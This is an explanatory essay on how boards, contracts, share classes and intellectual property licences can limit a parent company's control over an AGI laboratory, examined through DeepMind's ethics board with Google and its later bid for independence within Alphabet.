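# How boards, contracts and intellectual property rights govern AGI development inside corporate groups

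## How a parent company controls a subsidiary, and what can limit it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Several companies that set out to build it now belong to much larger companies or depend on them for money. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Microsoft has financed OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, since 2019, and Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. In each case, people at the smaller company tried to use boards, contracts and intellectual property rights to keep its backers from having sole control of the technology. Many of the contracts are secret, and outsiders know about them partly from court records and anonymous sources in news reports.

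People want limits on a parent company's control because whoever directs a system that can do most intellectual work gains a great deal of power, and a company that answers to shareholders has reasons to use that power quickly and for profit. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, warn that commercial pressure can lead developers to cut corners on safety. They also warn of "mission drift", in which new investors or an acquirer gradually pull a company away from its original purpose. But developers need rich backers, because training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, put the computing cost of one such model at $10 million to $100 million at the time, and cited a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion in the following years. Few organisations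 other than large technology companies and governments could pay that much.

### How shareholders get their way

A parent company controls one or more other companies, called its subsidiaries, and together they form a corporate group. Under the UK Companies Act's section on the *Meaning of “subsidiary” etc*, a company can control another by holding a majority of its votes, or by being a shareholder with the right to appoint or remove most of its board. A subsidiary is wholly owned when its only shareholders are the parent and those acting for the parent. DeepMind is a British company, while OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware in the US, so both UK and Delaware law matter here.

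Shareholders elect a company's directors. In Delaware, each share carries one vote unless the company's founding charter (the certificate of incorporation) sets a different number, according to the Delaware Code's *Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations*. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business. It also chooses the chief executive and other officers, unless the bylaws (the company's internal rules) set another method. Shareholders cannot bypass the board. In 2015 a Delaware court struck down a majority shareholder's attempt to appoint officers directly, as *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) recounts.

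Holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. A majority shareholder who wants a new chief executive can therefore replace the directors with people who will appoint one.

*The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*, the default rulebook for British private companies, also gives shareholders the more direct power to order the directors to do or not do a particular thing by special resolution, which takes 75 per cent of the votes. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, they can dismiss a director by simple majority, whatever the company has agreed with that director. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 5 Outline answers to problem questions* points out that the director may still be owed compensation. A parent that owns every share meets both thresholds alone.

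### When one company controls both signatories

In an invented case, Harbour, a large software company, owns every share of Lantern, an AI laboratory. The two sign a contract under which Harbour may not use Lantern's models in weapons unless a five-member ethics panel agrees. Two years later Harbour wins a defence order, but the panel refuses to agree. Harbour votes out Lantern's directors and elects its own employees, who sign a one-line amendment deleting the panel's veto. The amendment is valid because both parties to the contract have agreed to it. The panel's members have no say because they never signed the contract.

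Harbour could also break the contract without amending it. Lantern would then have a claim, but its directors decide whether to sue, and Harbour appoints them. A promise between a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary therefore binds the parent only if someone outside the parent's control can enforce it or must consent to changes. The same condition applies to the ethics and safety review agreement that DeepMind and Google reportedly signed before the 2014 purchase.

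In 1986 Panhandle Eastern, a gas pipeline company, was about to spin off its wholly owned subsidiary Anadarko as a separate company by giving Anadarko's shares to Panhandle's own shareholders. On 30 September, the day before the handover, Anadarko's board met to vote on rewritten contracts between the two companies. Anadarko's general counsel told the directors that the terms were unfair and that approving them would breach a duty to the incoming shareholders. Three directors with posts in the Panhandle group approved them over the objections of the other two. By Anadarko's account, one of the terms settled what Panhandle owed it for past breaches at less than ten cents on the dollar.

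Anadarko's new board voted unanimously to cancel the contracts, and the company sued Panhandle but lost. In *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp.* (1988), Justice Walsh wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders. They did not have to consider anyone else's interests until the shares changed hands. The ruling is narrower than its most quoted sentence suggests, because the court also gave some weight to a public notice that had warned investors to expect worse terms.

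In a 1984 antitrust case about the Copperweld Corporation and its subsidiary Regal Tube, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary have "a complete unity of interest" and that the parent can assert full control at any moment. The case decided only whether two such companies can conspire against competitors. Contracts between them generally do have legal force, and creditors and tax authorities take them seriously.

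Some law gives the subsidiary more protection. At least one US federal court has held that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary owe duties to the subsidiary itself, and British directors owe their duties to their company. Neither rule would probably save Lantern's panel, since Harbour would still choose the board's members.

### What there is to own or license

Harbour can use Lantern's models because it controls Lantern. A company that is only an investor or customer needs rights over the technology itself, as does a parent whose subsidiary has gained some independence.

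The owner of intellectual property can use it, sell it and stop others from using it. A licence is the owner's permission to use it on stated terms, such as for ten years or only in certain products. A licence can also end when a specified event occurs. Under the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, for example, some of Microsoft's rights were to end once OpenAI reached AGI.

An owner who grants a non-exclusive licence can still license the same technology to others, including the licensee's competitors. Under an exclusive licence, the owner promises to license nobody else and usually gives up its own use of the technology within the licensed field. If an exclusive licence covers every use and never expires, the owner keeps little more than legal title.

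Licence conditions can be specific. Meta let anyone download its Llama 2 model in 2023. According to Seger and colleagues, however, the licence barred developers with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model commercially, and barred everyone from using its output to train other large language models.

An AI system has several parts that a company can own, license or withhold separately. The first three rows below follow the definitions in Seger and colleagues.

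| Asset | What it is | What a holder can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, set during training, that turn an input into an output | Run the finished model, given its architecture and some code, and adapt it to new tasks |
| Architecture and inference code | The model's design and the software that runs it | Little without the weights |
| Training code and data | The software that sets the weights, and the material it learns from | Train a similar model, given enough computing power |
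| Training methods and know-how | Settings, data-cleaning procedures and what the staff have learned from past attempts | Build the next model without repeating the mistakes |

A licence controls some of these better than others. Weights are files that are easy to copy, and Seger and colleagues estimated in 2023 that they are usually smaller than 256 gigabytes. Meta at first gave the weights of its earlier LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but a week later they were on the public internet. Know-how is even harder to take back, because the licensee's engineers remember it after the licence ends. It also matters more over time, because a partner that holds only the weights can keep running the current model but may not be able to produce its successor.

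### Where a limit on the parent can be written

Lawyers can limit a parent company's control through a contract, a company charter, a special class of shares, or a separate legal owner such as a nonprofit or trust. The choice matters mostly because different people can change each one.

The parties to a contract can change it whenever they all agree. Harbour's contract failed because Harbour controlled every party, and adding a party it does not control would fix this. Lantern's founders could have signed the contract when they sold the company, with a term requiring their consent to any amendment. The ethics panel could also be a separate legal entity. Schuett and colleagues note that a company can contract to follow an outside board's decisions, whereas its managers can disband an internal board when they like. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight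 Board, which can overrule the company on what stays up on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust, which funds a separate company that hires the board's members. The separation is incomplete because Meta also appoints the trustees.

Even a well-drafted contract gives an ethics board only a weak remedy if the company breaches it. Schuett and colleagues write that such a board cannot force a company to obey, and that the worst legal consequence of a breach is contractual liability. This is slightly overstated, since courts do sometimes order a party to keep its promise when money would be a poor substitute. But the board could not count on such an order, and it would struggle to prove its losses from the breach.

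In most companies a charter is harder to change than a contract, but in a wholly owned company the difference is small. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board must first propose the amendment and holders of a majority of the shares must then approve it. Open Casebook, a free law textbook, stresses that neither the board nor the shareholders can amend the charter against the other's will. A sole shareholder can supply both approvals, after replacing the directors if necessary. A charter can require a 90 per cent vote for amendments, and the same vote to delete that requirement, but this does not stop a parent that holds all the shares. A Delaware charter can also transfer some of the board's powers to other people, so an ethics panel could hold real authority over how a model is used, but the parent could remove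 that authority by amending the charter.

The British equivalent of the charter is the articles of association, which shareholders can normally change by special resolution. They can also entrench a provision by setting stricter conditions for changing it. Myerson's *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association*, a law firm's guide, gives the consent of a third party as an example. This condition resembles the outside veto that Lantern lacked, but it would not stop a parent from changing the articles of a wholly owned subsidiary. Under the Companies Act's part on *A company's constitution*, entrenchment never prevents an amendment that all the members agree to, and a wholly owned company effectively has one member.

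A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. This legally protects directors who put safety ahead of profit. Outsiders get very little protection, because the directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries and a court will accept any informed and disinterested balance that a person of sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue over the balance (for a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less). If Harbour made Lantern a PBC and kept all the shares, only Harbour could sue.

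A special class of shares works better, if someone other than the parent holds it. A Delaware charter can let one class elect some of the directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Suppose an outside trust holds a class that elects three of Lantern's five directors, and Harbour holds everything else. Harbour could own 99 per cent of the economic value and still be unable to replace the board's majority. It also cannot abolish the class by amending the charter on its own, because the board has to propose the amendment, and a change that harms a class's rights needs a separate majority vote of that class. Under British law, a simple majority of votes can dismiss any director, so lawyers commonly give the special shares extra votes on that question. The protection lasts only as long as the outsider keeps the shares, because Harbour would wholly own Lantern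 again if it bought them.

The most thorough change is to give the company, or its intellectual property, to a separate legal owner. If a nonprofit independent of Harbour owns Lantern's models and licenses them to Harbour, Harbour cannot rewrite the licence alone. Trustees can change a trust's terms only as far as the trust deed and the law permit. The governing body of a Delaware nonprofit without shares can amend the charter by majority vote, unless the charter also requires the approval of the nonprofit's members. The protection the charter gives then depends heavily on how the few people on that body are chosen and who can remove them.

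Britain has a company form that suits such an owner, the company limited by guarantee, which has no shares. Its members promise a fixed sum towards its debts if it fails, and they control it much as shareholders would. Company Law Club's *Companies Limited by Guarantee* explains that they have no stake they can sell, so a buyer cannot take the company over by purchasing shares. A single guarantor can still control the company and be its only director, according to the UK government's guide, *Set up a private limited company*, so the form does not ensure independence. A guarantee company can borrow and take donations, but raising money is harder because it cannot sell shares to investors. An AI developer in this form that needed billions of dollars' worth of computing would probably have to offer a large company a licence to its technology in exchange.

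## An ethics board created by an acquisition contract: DeepMind and Google, 2013 to 2015

DeepMind's founders had their best chance to limit Google's control before they sold the company, when they could still refuse to sell. Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg had started it in London in 2010 to build AGI. Hassabis had always told employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep the technology from becoming dangerous. He gave up on independence when large companies began paying heavily for AI researchers, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the period. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his students auctioned their services. DeepMind bid but quickly dropped out, and Google won at $44 million.

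By the end of that year Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind, and the founders set two conditions. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. Google accepted both conditions. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, refused them, though he offered the founders more money than Google did.

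### The terms of the sale

Reports differ on how much Google paid for DeepMind. The Information, a technology news site, revealed the ethics board on 26 January 2014, citing two people familiar with the deal, and put the price at more than $500 million. Metz and colleagues give $650 million. The Guardian reported £400 million, which was roughly the same amount at the exchange rate of the time.

The founders seem to have accepted a lower price to get their conditions, which is good evidence that they cared about them. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian that Google's offer was not the best financially. He said DeepMind took it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board, though he did not know the details of the negotiations. In an interview with Fortune, Hassabis also discussed turning down a higher offer from Facebook (now Meta). Nobody has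 published the size of the gap. Google had other attractions, including computing power and steady funding. At a public lecture in November 2015, Hassabis gave Google's support for an ethics committee as only part of the reason for selling (Bell, 2015, *Will smart machines out-create us?*, Royal Television Society).

In late 2013, Elon Musk and Luke Nosek, both DeepMind investors, tried to raise enough money to block Google's acquisition of the company. Musk had invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, describes a Skype call in which Musk told Hassabis that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, should not control the future of AI. Musk and Nosek failed to block the deal, but Google later gave Musk a seat on the ethics board that was supposed to oversee DeepMind.

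The military ban was the simpler of the two conditions because it needed no committee to apply it, only agreement on what counted as military use. Mizroch's June 2015 Wall Street Journal article, *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*, described it as also covering intelligence work. The ban applied to DeepMind's work, but there is no sign that it applied to AI that Google developed elsewhere. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* recounts that by 2026 Google had agreed to let the US Department of War use its models.

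The board was a more unusual request, because it left future decisions about the technology to a group that Google might not control. Don Harrison, who negotiated for Google, said the board reduced control over the asset Google was buying. His complaint suggests Google's side expected the board to have some real effect.

### What the review agreement reportedly says

For five years outsiders knew little about the board except that it existed. Then Hodson (2019), in *DeepMind and Google*, an article for the Economist's magazine 1843, described the contract behind it. He reported that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. The agreement gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's "core AGI technology", whenever it might arrive, and prevented Google from taking DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. The board also gave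 DeepMind "solid legal backing" for keeping any AGI out of Google's sole control. All three founders reportedly sat on it.

The contract's reported name, signatories and legal strength all come from one unnamed person, whom Hodson described as familiar with the transaction. There is much stronger evidence that Google agreed to some kind of board: The Information had two sources for it in 2014, and Hassabis and Suleyman both later confirmed it publicly. But neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders can only guess what its main terms mean.

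The word "unilaterally" in the agreement is hard to interpret. Google bought all of DeepMind, but DeepMind remained a separate company that could hold its own patents, code and model weights. On a narrow reading, the agreement only stopped Google from moving those assets to another part of the group without consent, and Google could still have told DeepMind what to do with them. On a broader reading, the ethics board would decide who could use an AGI and for what, whichever company held the legal title, so Google would need permission to deploy technology it owned. The agreement may also have only required Google to consult the board before acting. The broader reading best fits Hodson's report that the board would control the technology.

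"Core AGI technology" is just as unclear. If it means a finished AGI system, Google could freely use everything DeepMind built before that, and Google's engineers would learn how it worked. Google did use DeepMind's earlier systems, including to manage energy in its data centres and adjust screen brightness on Android phones. If the term includes methods that DeepMind was developing on the way to AGI, the board would have had authority over much of DeepMind's ordinary research from the start. The line between the two is hard to draw. In his 2015 lecture, Hassabis explained AGI as "the idea of a general learning system", and DeepMind already had a program that taught itself to play Atari games.

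Someone also has to decide whether AGI exists, and no published account identifies who. Google could use that power to delay the declaration indefinitely, while the founders could use it to declare AGI early and take control of a valuable product.

No one has reported what happens if the board's vote is tied. Suppose it had six members, three founders and three Google executives, and they split evenly over whether Google could use a new system. The tie would block Google if it needed the board's approval, but not if it could go ahead unless the board objected. Attendance rules could matter as much. If Google could go ahead unless the board objected, and a valid vote required four members to be present, Google's three could prevent any objection by staying away. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high voting threshold or attendance requirement can bias an ethics board towards inaction. The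 rule for what happens when the board doesn't act remains secret, so it is unclear whether inaction would have favoured Google or DeepMind.

The biggest gap is who signed the contract. Hodson's source said "both parties" signed, which suggests the two companies. Google could then have had the contract rewritten once the sale closed, as Harbour did with Lantern's, unless the founders also signed in their own names or had to consent to any amendment.

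When Alphabet became Google's parent company in 2015, it also became unclear whether the agreement applied to Alphabet. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* presumed that it did. But a contract does not normally bind a company that has not signed it, even if that company owns one of the signatories.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The board first met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after Google announced the purchase. Three people familiar with the meeting told Metz and colleagues that it took place in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Isaacson writes that Page and Hassabis attended with Google's then chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others.

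Isaacson calls the group a "safety council", and his order of events puts the meeting before Musk's conversation with President Obama in May 2015. The August date is probably right, since Metz and colleagues give an exact day and three sources, while Isaacson gives no date.

Nobody has reported that the meeting decided anything. One likely reason is that its members disagreed about what they were there to prevent. About a month earlier, at Musk's birthday party in California, Page had argued that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that different kinds of intelligence would compete until the best won. Musk said this would doom humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. The two men stopped speaking soon afterwards, and then both served on the oversight board.

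The board also had very little to decide, and if its authority covered only AGI, it had nothing to rule on in 2015. In November of that year Hassabis said that human-level AI was "many decades away". In January 2016 he told The Guardian that the board's purpose for the time being was to educate its members, and that nothing major had happened that was worth announcing. *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a profile in MIT Technology Review, reports his view that DeepMind's engineers did not yet need ethics advice when planning experiments.

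Musk concluded that the council was worthless. By the end of the year, he and Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up incubator, had founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory to counter Google. Hoffman later sat on OpenAI's board. Hassabis was furious, according to *The Infinity Machine*, a book about him and DeepMind (Mallaby, 2026). Mallaby writes that DeepMind had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and that they listened to its plans and then "used what they had heard to double-cross him". The two men had no further part in overseeing DeepMind, and Isaacson describes the SpaceX meeting as the council's first and only one.

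It is unclear how much that afternoon contributed to OpenAI's founding, because Musk had objected to Google's control of DeepMind since 2013 and might well have backed a competitor anyway. But the episode exposed a problem with recruiting outsiders. An oversight board needs to see confidential plans, and the outsiders who understand them best may also be able to use them. The companies could have asked members to sign confidentiality terms or to promise not to start a competitor. No public account records whether they did.

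DeepMind still spoke of an ethics board after OpenAI's launch. In January 2016 Hassabis said it was "progressing very well" and called it "an internal board". The MIT Technology Review profile describes its members as philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, which does not sound much like the group at SpaceX, and Hodson later reported that the founders were on the board. Google and DeepMind may have replaced the 2015 members, or there may have been two bodies, one with contractual power over AGI and another for general discussion. Hassabis said in the same profile that the members' names would probably be made public "shortly", but in January 2017 DeepMind was still refusing to give them to The Guardian.

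### How the design compares with other ethics boards

Schuett and colleagues describe the choices a company faces when creating an ethics board, including whether the board is inside or outside the company, whether its decisions are binding, who appoints its members and who pays for it. Most of these answers are missing for DeepMind's board. Meta's Oversight Board is a useful comparison because it is external and works under published rules. The table's details about Meta come from Schuett and colleagues and describe the board as of 2023.

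| Design choice | DeepMind's ethics board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position | "Internal", according to Hassabis | A trust and a separate company |
| Force of decisions | Reportedly binding on AGI | Binding on content decisions |
| First members | Selection process unknown | A special committee appointed them |
| Later members | Selection process unknown | A committee of the board selects them |
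| Length of service | Unknown | Three years, renewable twice |
| Voting | Unknown | Majority of members present |
| Money | Source unknown | Meta funds the trust several years ahead; budget of $20 million a year |

Hassabis described the board as internal, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it had solid legal backing. Schuett and colleagues think it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. The company controls the board's structure, and the members are employees, who have less protection than outsiders if they anger management. An internal board does have better access to information, which matters a great deal when it oversees unpublished research.

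Hassabis may have meant only that the board's discussions were confidential, since he mentioned confidentiality in the same sentence. A contract between DeepMind and Google could also have made an insider panel's decisions binding on both companies. Such a panel would have been stronger than an ordinary internal committee, as long as Google could not amend the contract on its own.

The founders' reported seats raise a different problem, because they would have been judging their own laboratory. They knew the technology well and had good reason to resist Google, but they also worked for Google, where Hassabis was a vice president of engineering. Futurism took Hodson's article to mean that an AGI might stay in the hands of Hassabis and his team, whereas the founders had originally asked for an independent board of technologists and ethicists. A board that the founders dominated might have protected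 DeepMind from Google without providing any check on the laboratory itself.

How long any such protection lasted would have depended on how board members were appointed. If Google could fill vacancies, its influence would have grown each time a founder left. Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent when it chooses its own new members, and that a company should not be able to remove members for their substantive decisions. They also stress the importance of the first appointments. In 2019 Google announced a separate body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, and closed it a week later after protests over some of its eight members.

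A company can also undermine a board by threatening to withhold money. Meta reduces this risk by paying the trust years in advance. DeepMind took a different approach with a second panel, which covered its health work with British public hospitals. Suleyman said that the members would receive no pay, sign no contract and be free to speak publicly. The panel, which included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal the Lancet, first met in June 2016. It planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. The panel had independence and publicity but apparently no power to stop anything. The main ethics board reportedly had that power but operated in secret.

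The secrecy made it harder for the board to use publicity, which can be effective even where a board has no legal remedy. Schuett and colleagues note that members can publish their objections or resign in protest. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, resigned publicly when the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. If members of DeepMind's board had resigned, the public would probably never have heard about it.

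Suleyman seems to have disliked the secrecy. When Mizroch asked in 2015 why Google would not identify the members, Suleyman said he had raised the same point with Page, but added, "Fundamentally we remain a corporation". He would not say how Google chose the members or what powers they had. In 2014, Google had run a public advisory council, with open meetings, on the European "right to be forgotten".

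Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, defended DeepMind's slow and quiet approach. He told The Guardian that because the board was meant to deal with long-term issues, doing it well probably mattered more than doing it quickly. He also said he could not think of another small group that had set up such a mechanism while a large company was buying it. His argument is a fair defence of taking time to choose and brief members, but it is weaker as a reason to hide the appointment and voting rules, since publishing them would not have revealed anything about DeepMind's research.

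Meta's board shows one way to appoint and pay outsiders, but it has had a much easier job. When it overrules Meta, the company usually just has to restore or remove a post. A board that stopped Google from using an AGI could cost Google many billions of dollars, which would give the company a strong reason to look for a way around the contract. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to refuse to create such a powerful board, as Facebook did in its talks with DeepMind.

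### Was the legal backing solid?

The claim by Hodson's source has some merit. DeepMind reportedly signed the agreement while Google was still an outside bidder and Facebook was a serious alternative, so the founders could insist on substantive terms. Harrison's complaint about reduced control and Facebook's refusal suggest that the buyers took the conditions seriously.

Mallaby's account makes it unlikely that the board was an effective check in practice. DeepMind shared its plans with members who then helped to set up a competitor, and there is no report that the board ever voted on anything. The contract may still have been legally strong, since a board can have strong powers and never use them. Whether it was "solid" depends on who could take Google to court if it broke its promise and who had to agree to amendments. Hodson's report covers neither point, and there is no known case of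 Google testing the agreement.

The founders' behaviour also counts against the claim. They soon began years of talks about turning DeepMind into a separate company, which they would have had less reason to do if they had trusted the agreement to protect their most important technology. This evidence is not conclusive, because they may have wanted independence for other reasons too.

In these early years, DeepMind's staff were probably a better protection than the contract. The laboratory had almost 150 researchers by late 2015, and Google had already paid $44 million to hire three people. If Google had seized the technology against the founders' wishes, many researchers might have left, and Google would have struggled to continue the work without them. That protection would be weakest once DeepMind had built an AGI, because Google could then run the system, and perhaps improve it, without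 the people who made it.

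## Independent directors for a subsidiary: DeepMind's attempt to leave Google, 2015 to 2021

On 10 August 2015, four days before DeepMind's ethics board met at SpaceX, Google announced that it would become one of several companies under a new parent, Alphabet. Larry Page became head of Alphabet, and Sundar Pichai took over Google, which kept search, advertising, YouTube and Android. Businesses with little connection to those products, such as the thermostat maker Nest and the longevity laboratory Calico, became Alphabet companies with their own chief executives.

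The reorganisation gave DeepMind's founders a model for leaving Google while staying in Alphabet. DeepMind could become a separate company alongside Google, as Nest had, and Hassabis would then report to Page instead of Pichai. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, called Page a sympathiser at the highest level and noted that Page's father had studied neural networks.

A transfer of this kind would only have changed which executives supervised DeepMind. Alphabet would still have owned every share, and Page could retire or change his mind. The founders therefore wanted a board that Alphabet did not control, and at one stage they wanted to end Alphabet's ownership of the company. Lawyers and bankers worked on the effort, code-named Project Mario, for three years, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on an interview with Mallaby about his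 book.

Neither company has published the proposals, so what is known of them comes from Mallaby and other journalists. DeepMind has confirmed little, though it acknowledged in a 2021 statement to The Verge that it had explored "different structures within the Alphabet group" (quoted in TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*).

### Nine directors and five votes

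One proposal would have given DeepMind a board with three directors from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. A motion would have needed five of the nine votes, so if the DeepMind and Alphabet directors disagreed, each side would have needed two of the independents to win.

Suppose Alphabet's directors want to release a new system and DeepMind's directors think it is unsafe. The release goes ahead by five votes to four if two independent directors side with Alphabet, and fails by the same margin if only one does.

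If one independent director were absent, the other two could split and leave the board tied four to four. The default articles for British private companies give the chair a casting vote in a tie, so the company that supplied the chair would win unless DeepMind and Alphabet had written a different rule.

The choice of independents would have mattered even more, because whoever picked the three could have gained a large advantage from candidates who looked only mildly sympathetic to their side. If each independent sides with Alphabet in a dispute with probability *p*, and the three decide separately, Alphabet wins with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Alphabet wins half the disputes if the independents are neutral (*p* = 0.5), about 65 per cent if each leans slightly towards it (*p* = 0.6), and about 78 per cent at *p* = 0.7.

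DeepMind's directors were also more vulnerable to pressure than Alphabet's, because Alphabet paid DeepMind's executives and DeepMind had no leverage over Alphabet's. If one DeepMind director sided with Alphabet, Alphabet would have four votes and need only one independent director for a majority.

British law would also have limited the independent directors' freedom. Directors must promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members as a whole, and a wholly owned subsidiary's only member is its parent. They must consider the effects on the community and the environment, but an independent director who voted to keep a profitable system off the market would have had to defend the decision as good for Alphabet in the long run. A company may adopt other purposes, which its directors must then pursue. The independent directors on a 3-3-3 board could have put the public ahead of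 the shareholder only if DeepMind's articles had included a purpose that required it.

### What the shareholder could do about the board

This arithmetic holds only if the nine directors keep their seats. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*, in the official UK register, lists Alphabet as holding at least 75 per cent of DeepMind's votes and the right to appoint or remove directors. Alphabet's listing dates from 6 April 2016, when Britain began requiring companies to report who controls them. In November 2019 a British holding company, DeepMind Holdings, replaced Alphabet on the register with the same powers, but Alphabet remained the ultimate owner.

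Alphabet could therefore have dismissed any of the nine directors by a simple-majority resolution under section 168 of the *Companies Act 2006*. *How Do I Appoint or Remove a Company Director in the UK?*, a guide by the law firm LegalVision, explains that the resolution needs 28 days' notice and must be passed at a meeting rather than in writing. The director can speak at the meeting and have a written defence sent to every shareholder. At DeepMind, however, Alphabet was the only shareholder, so it could have heard an independent director's defence and still dismissed him.

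Even the 28 days were not guaranteed, because section 168 leaves other powers of removal intact. A subsidiary's articles often let the parent dismiss a director just by sending a notice.

A long contract would have entitled a removed director to compensation, but it would not have kept them on the board, and Alphabet could easily have afforded to pay off three part-time directors. In December 1933 a British company called Southern Foundries appointed a Mr Shirlaw as managing director for ten years. Federated Foundries then took the company over, adopted new articles that let it remove any Southern director, and used them to remove Shirlaw in March 1937. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that Southern owed him damages. In the extracts from the judgment in legalguide.ie's *Termination of Office*, Lord Wright distinguishes the power to dismiss from the right to dismiss.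 The new owner had the power to remove Shirlaw, but Southern had no right to end his contract early.

A British company can get around section 168 by giving a director's shares extra votes on any resolution to remove that director. In *Bushell v Faith* (1970), Mr Faith and his two sisters each owned 100 of the 300 shares in a company that held a block of flats. The sisters voted to remove him as a director, but the company's articles tripled the votes on a director's shares in such a resolution, so he won by 300 votes to 200. The House of Lords upheld the article. Lord Reid agreed only "with some reluctance", as he thought its purpose was obviously to evade the statute. Lord Upjohn reasoned that Parliament had never tried to stop companies from attaching whatever votes they liked to their shares.

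Lord Donovan justified the result partly by the need to protect small family companies from quarrels, so a judge might have less sympathy for a weighted vote in a subsidiary worth billions. But Lord Upjohn's reasoning does not depend on a company's size, so a weighted vote would probably have worked for DeepMind.

Giving the independents extra votes against their removal would have required them to own shares. Suppose Alphabet kept 1,000 shares and each of three independents received one, which carried 1,003 votes on any resolution to remove its holder. Alphabet would lose that vote by 1,002 to 1,003 even with the support of the other two independents. But it could first delete the article granting the extra votes. This takes 75 per cent of the vote, and Alphabet would hold 1,000 of the 1,003 ordinary votes. Faith did not have this problem, because he owned a third of the company and his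 sisters could not reach 75 per cent without him. The independents' shares would also have needed extra votes on changes to the articles. If each share carried 112 votes on such changes, Alphabet would have just under 75 per cent of the vote.

Alphabet had other ways to defeat a hostile majority on the board, each of which would have needed its own safeguard.

| What Alphabet could do | Votes it would need | What would stop it |
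|---|---|---|
| Dismiss an independent director | More than half | Extra votes for that director's share |
| Delete the article granting the extra votes | 75 per cent | Extra votes on any change to that article |
| Appoint four more directors, giving it 7 votes out of 13 | More than half | An article that fixes the board at nine and says who fills each seat |
| Order the board to take, or not to take, a particular step | 75 per cent | An article removing this power, protected from deletion in the same way |

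The independents would also have had to pass their shares to their successors on leaving, so that Alphabet could never buy them.

Alphabet could more simply have signed a contract with an outsider, perhaps a charity, promising not to vote its shares to remove an independent director or change the board. In 1992 the House of Lords held, in a dispute over a Northern Irish brick company, that shareholders can bind themselves in this way, although the company itself cannot sign away its legal powers. The outsider could then have asked a court to stop Alphabet from breaking the agreement, but only if it was willing to sue one of the richest companies in the world.

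Without such devices, a 3-3-3 board could have governed DeepMind only for as long as Alphabet tolerated its decisions. To overrule it, Alphabet's executives would still have had to dismiss well-known outsiders, who could then tell the public what the dispute was about. That prospect might deter a company on an ordinary question, but it would be a weak deterrent when a working AGI was at stake.

### Research outside, products inside

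By 2016 the talks had produced a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main points that is usually not binding until lawyers turn it into full contracts. Pichai objected to letting DeepMind go because AI was central to Google's products. That year he was telling customers and investors that Google was becoming an "AI-first" company, which was hard to reconcile with putting its best AI laboratory under an outside board.

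Another proposal, meant to accommodate him, would have split DeepMind in two. An applied arm would stay inside Google and work on its products, and the research laboratory would become a separate company. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, also lists a partial spin-out among the options DeepMind's leaders put forward.

The split had some logic, because DeepMind already had people doing both kinds of work and most of what Google could use immediately came from the applied side, including software for cooling its data centres. In 2016 DeepMind said this software had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent, though insiders told Hodson that such claims were exaggerated. Google would have kept its product engineers, and the founders would have kept control of the research they considered dangerous.

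It would have been much harder to decide which side a new discovery belonged to. The method behind a game-playing program might, a year later, be useful for advertising or for a general-purpose assistant. If the research company had to hand over anything with a commercial use, it would eventually have handed over AGI, the most commercially useful thing it could make. If it could refuse, Google's applied arm would slowly run out of new methods. The founders would have needed a written rule for transfers and someone both sides trusted to apply it.

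Funding was another weakness. According to Hodson, DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million in 2017 for services such as the data-centre work. If the applied arm had taken that income, the research company would have had almost no revenue of its own.

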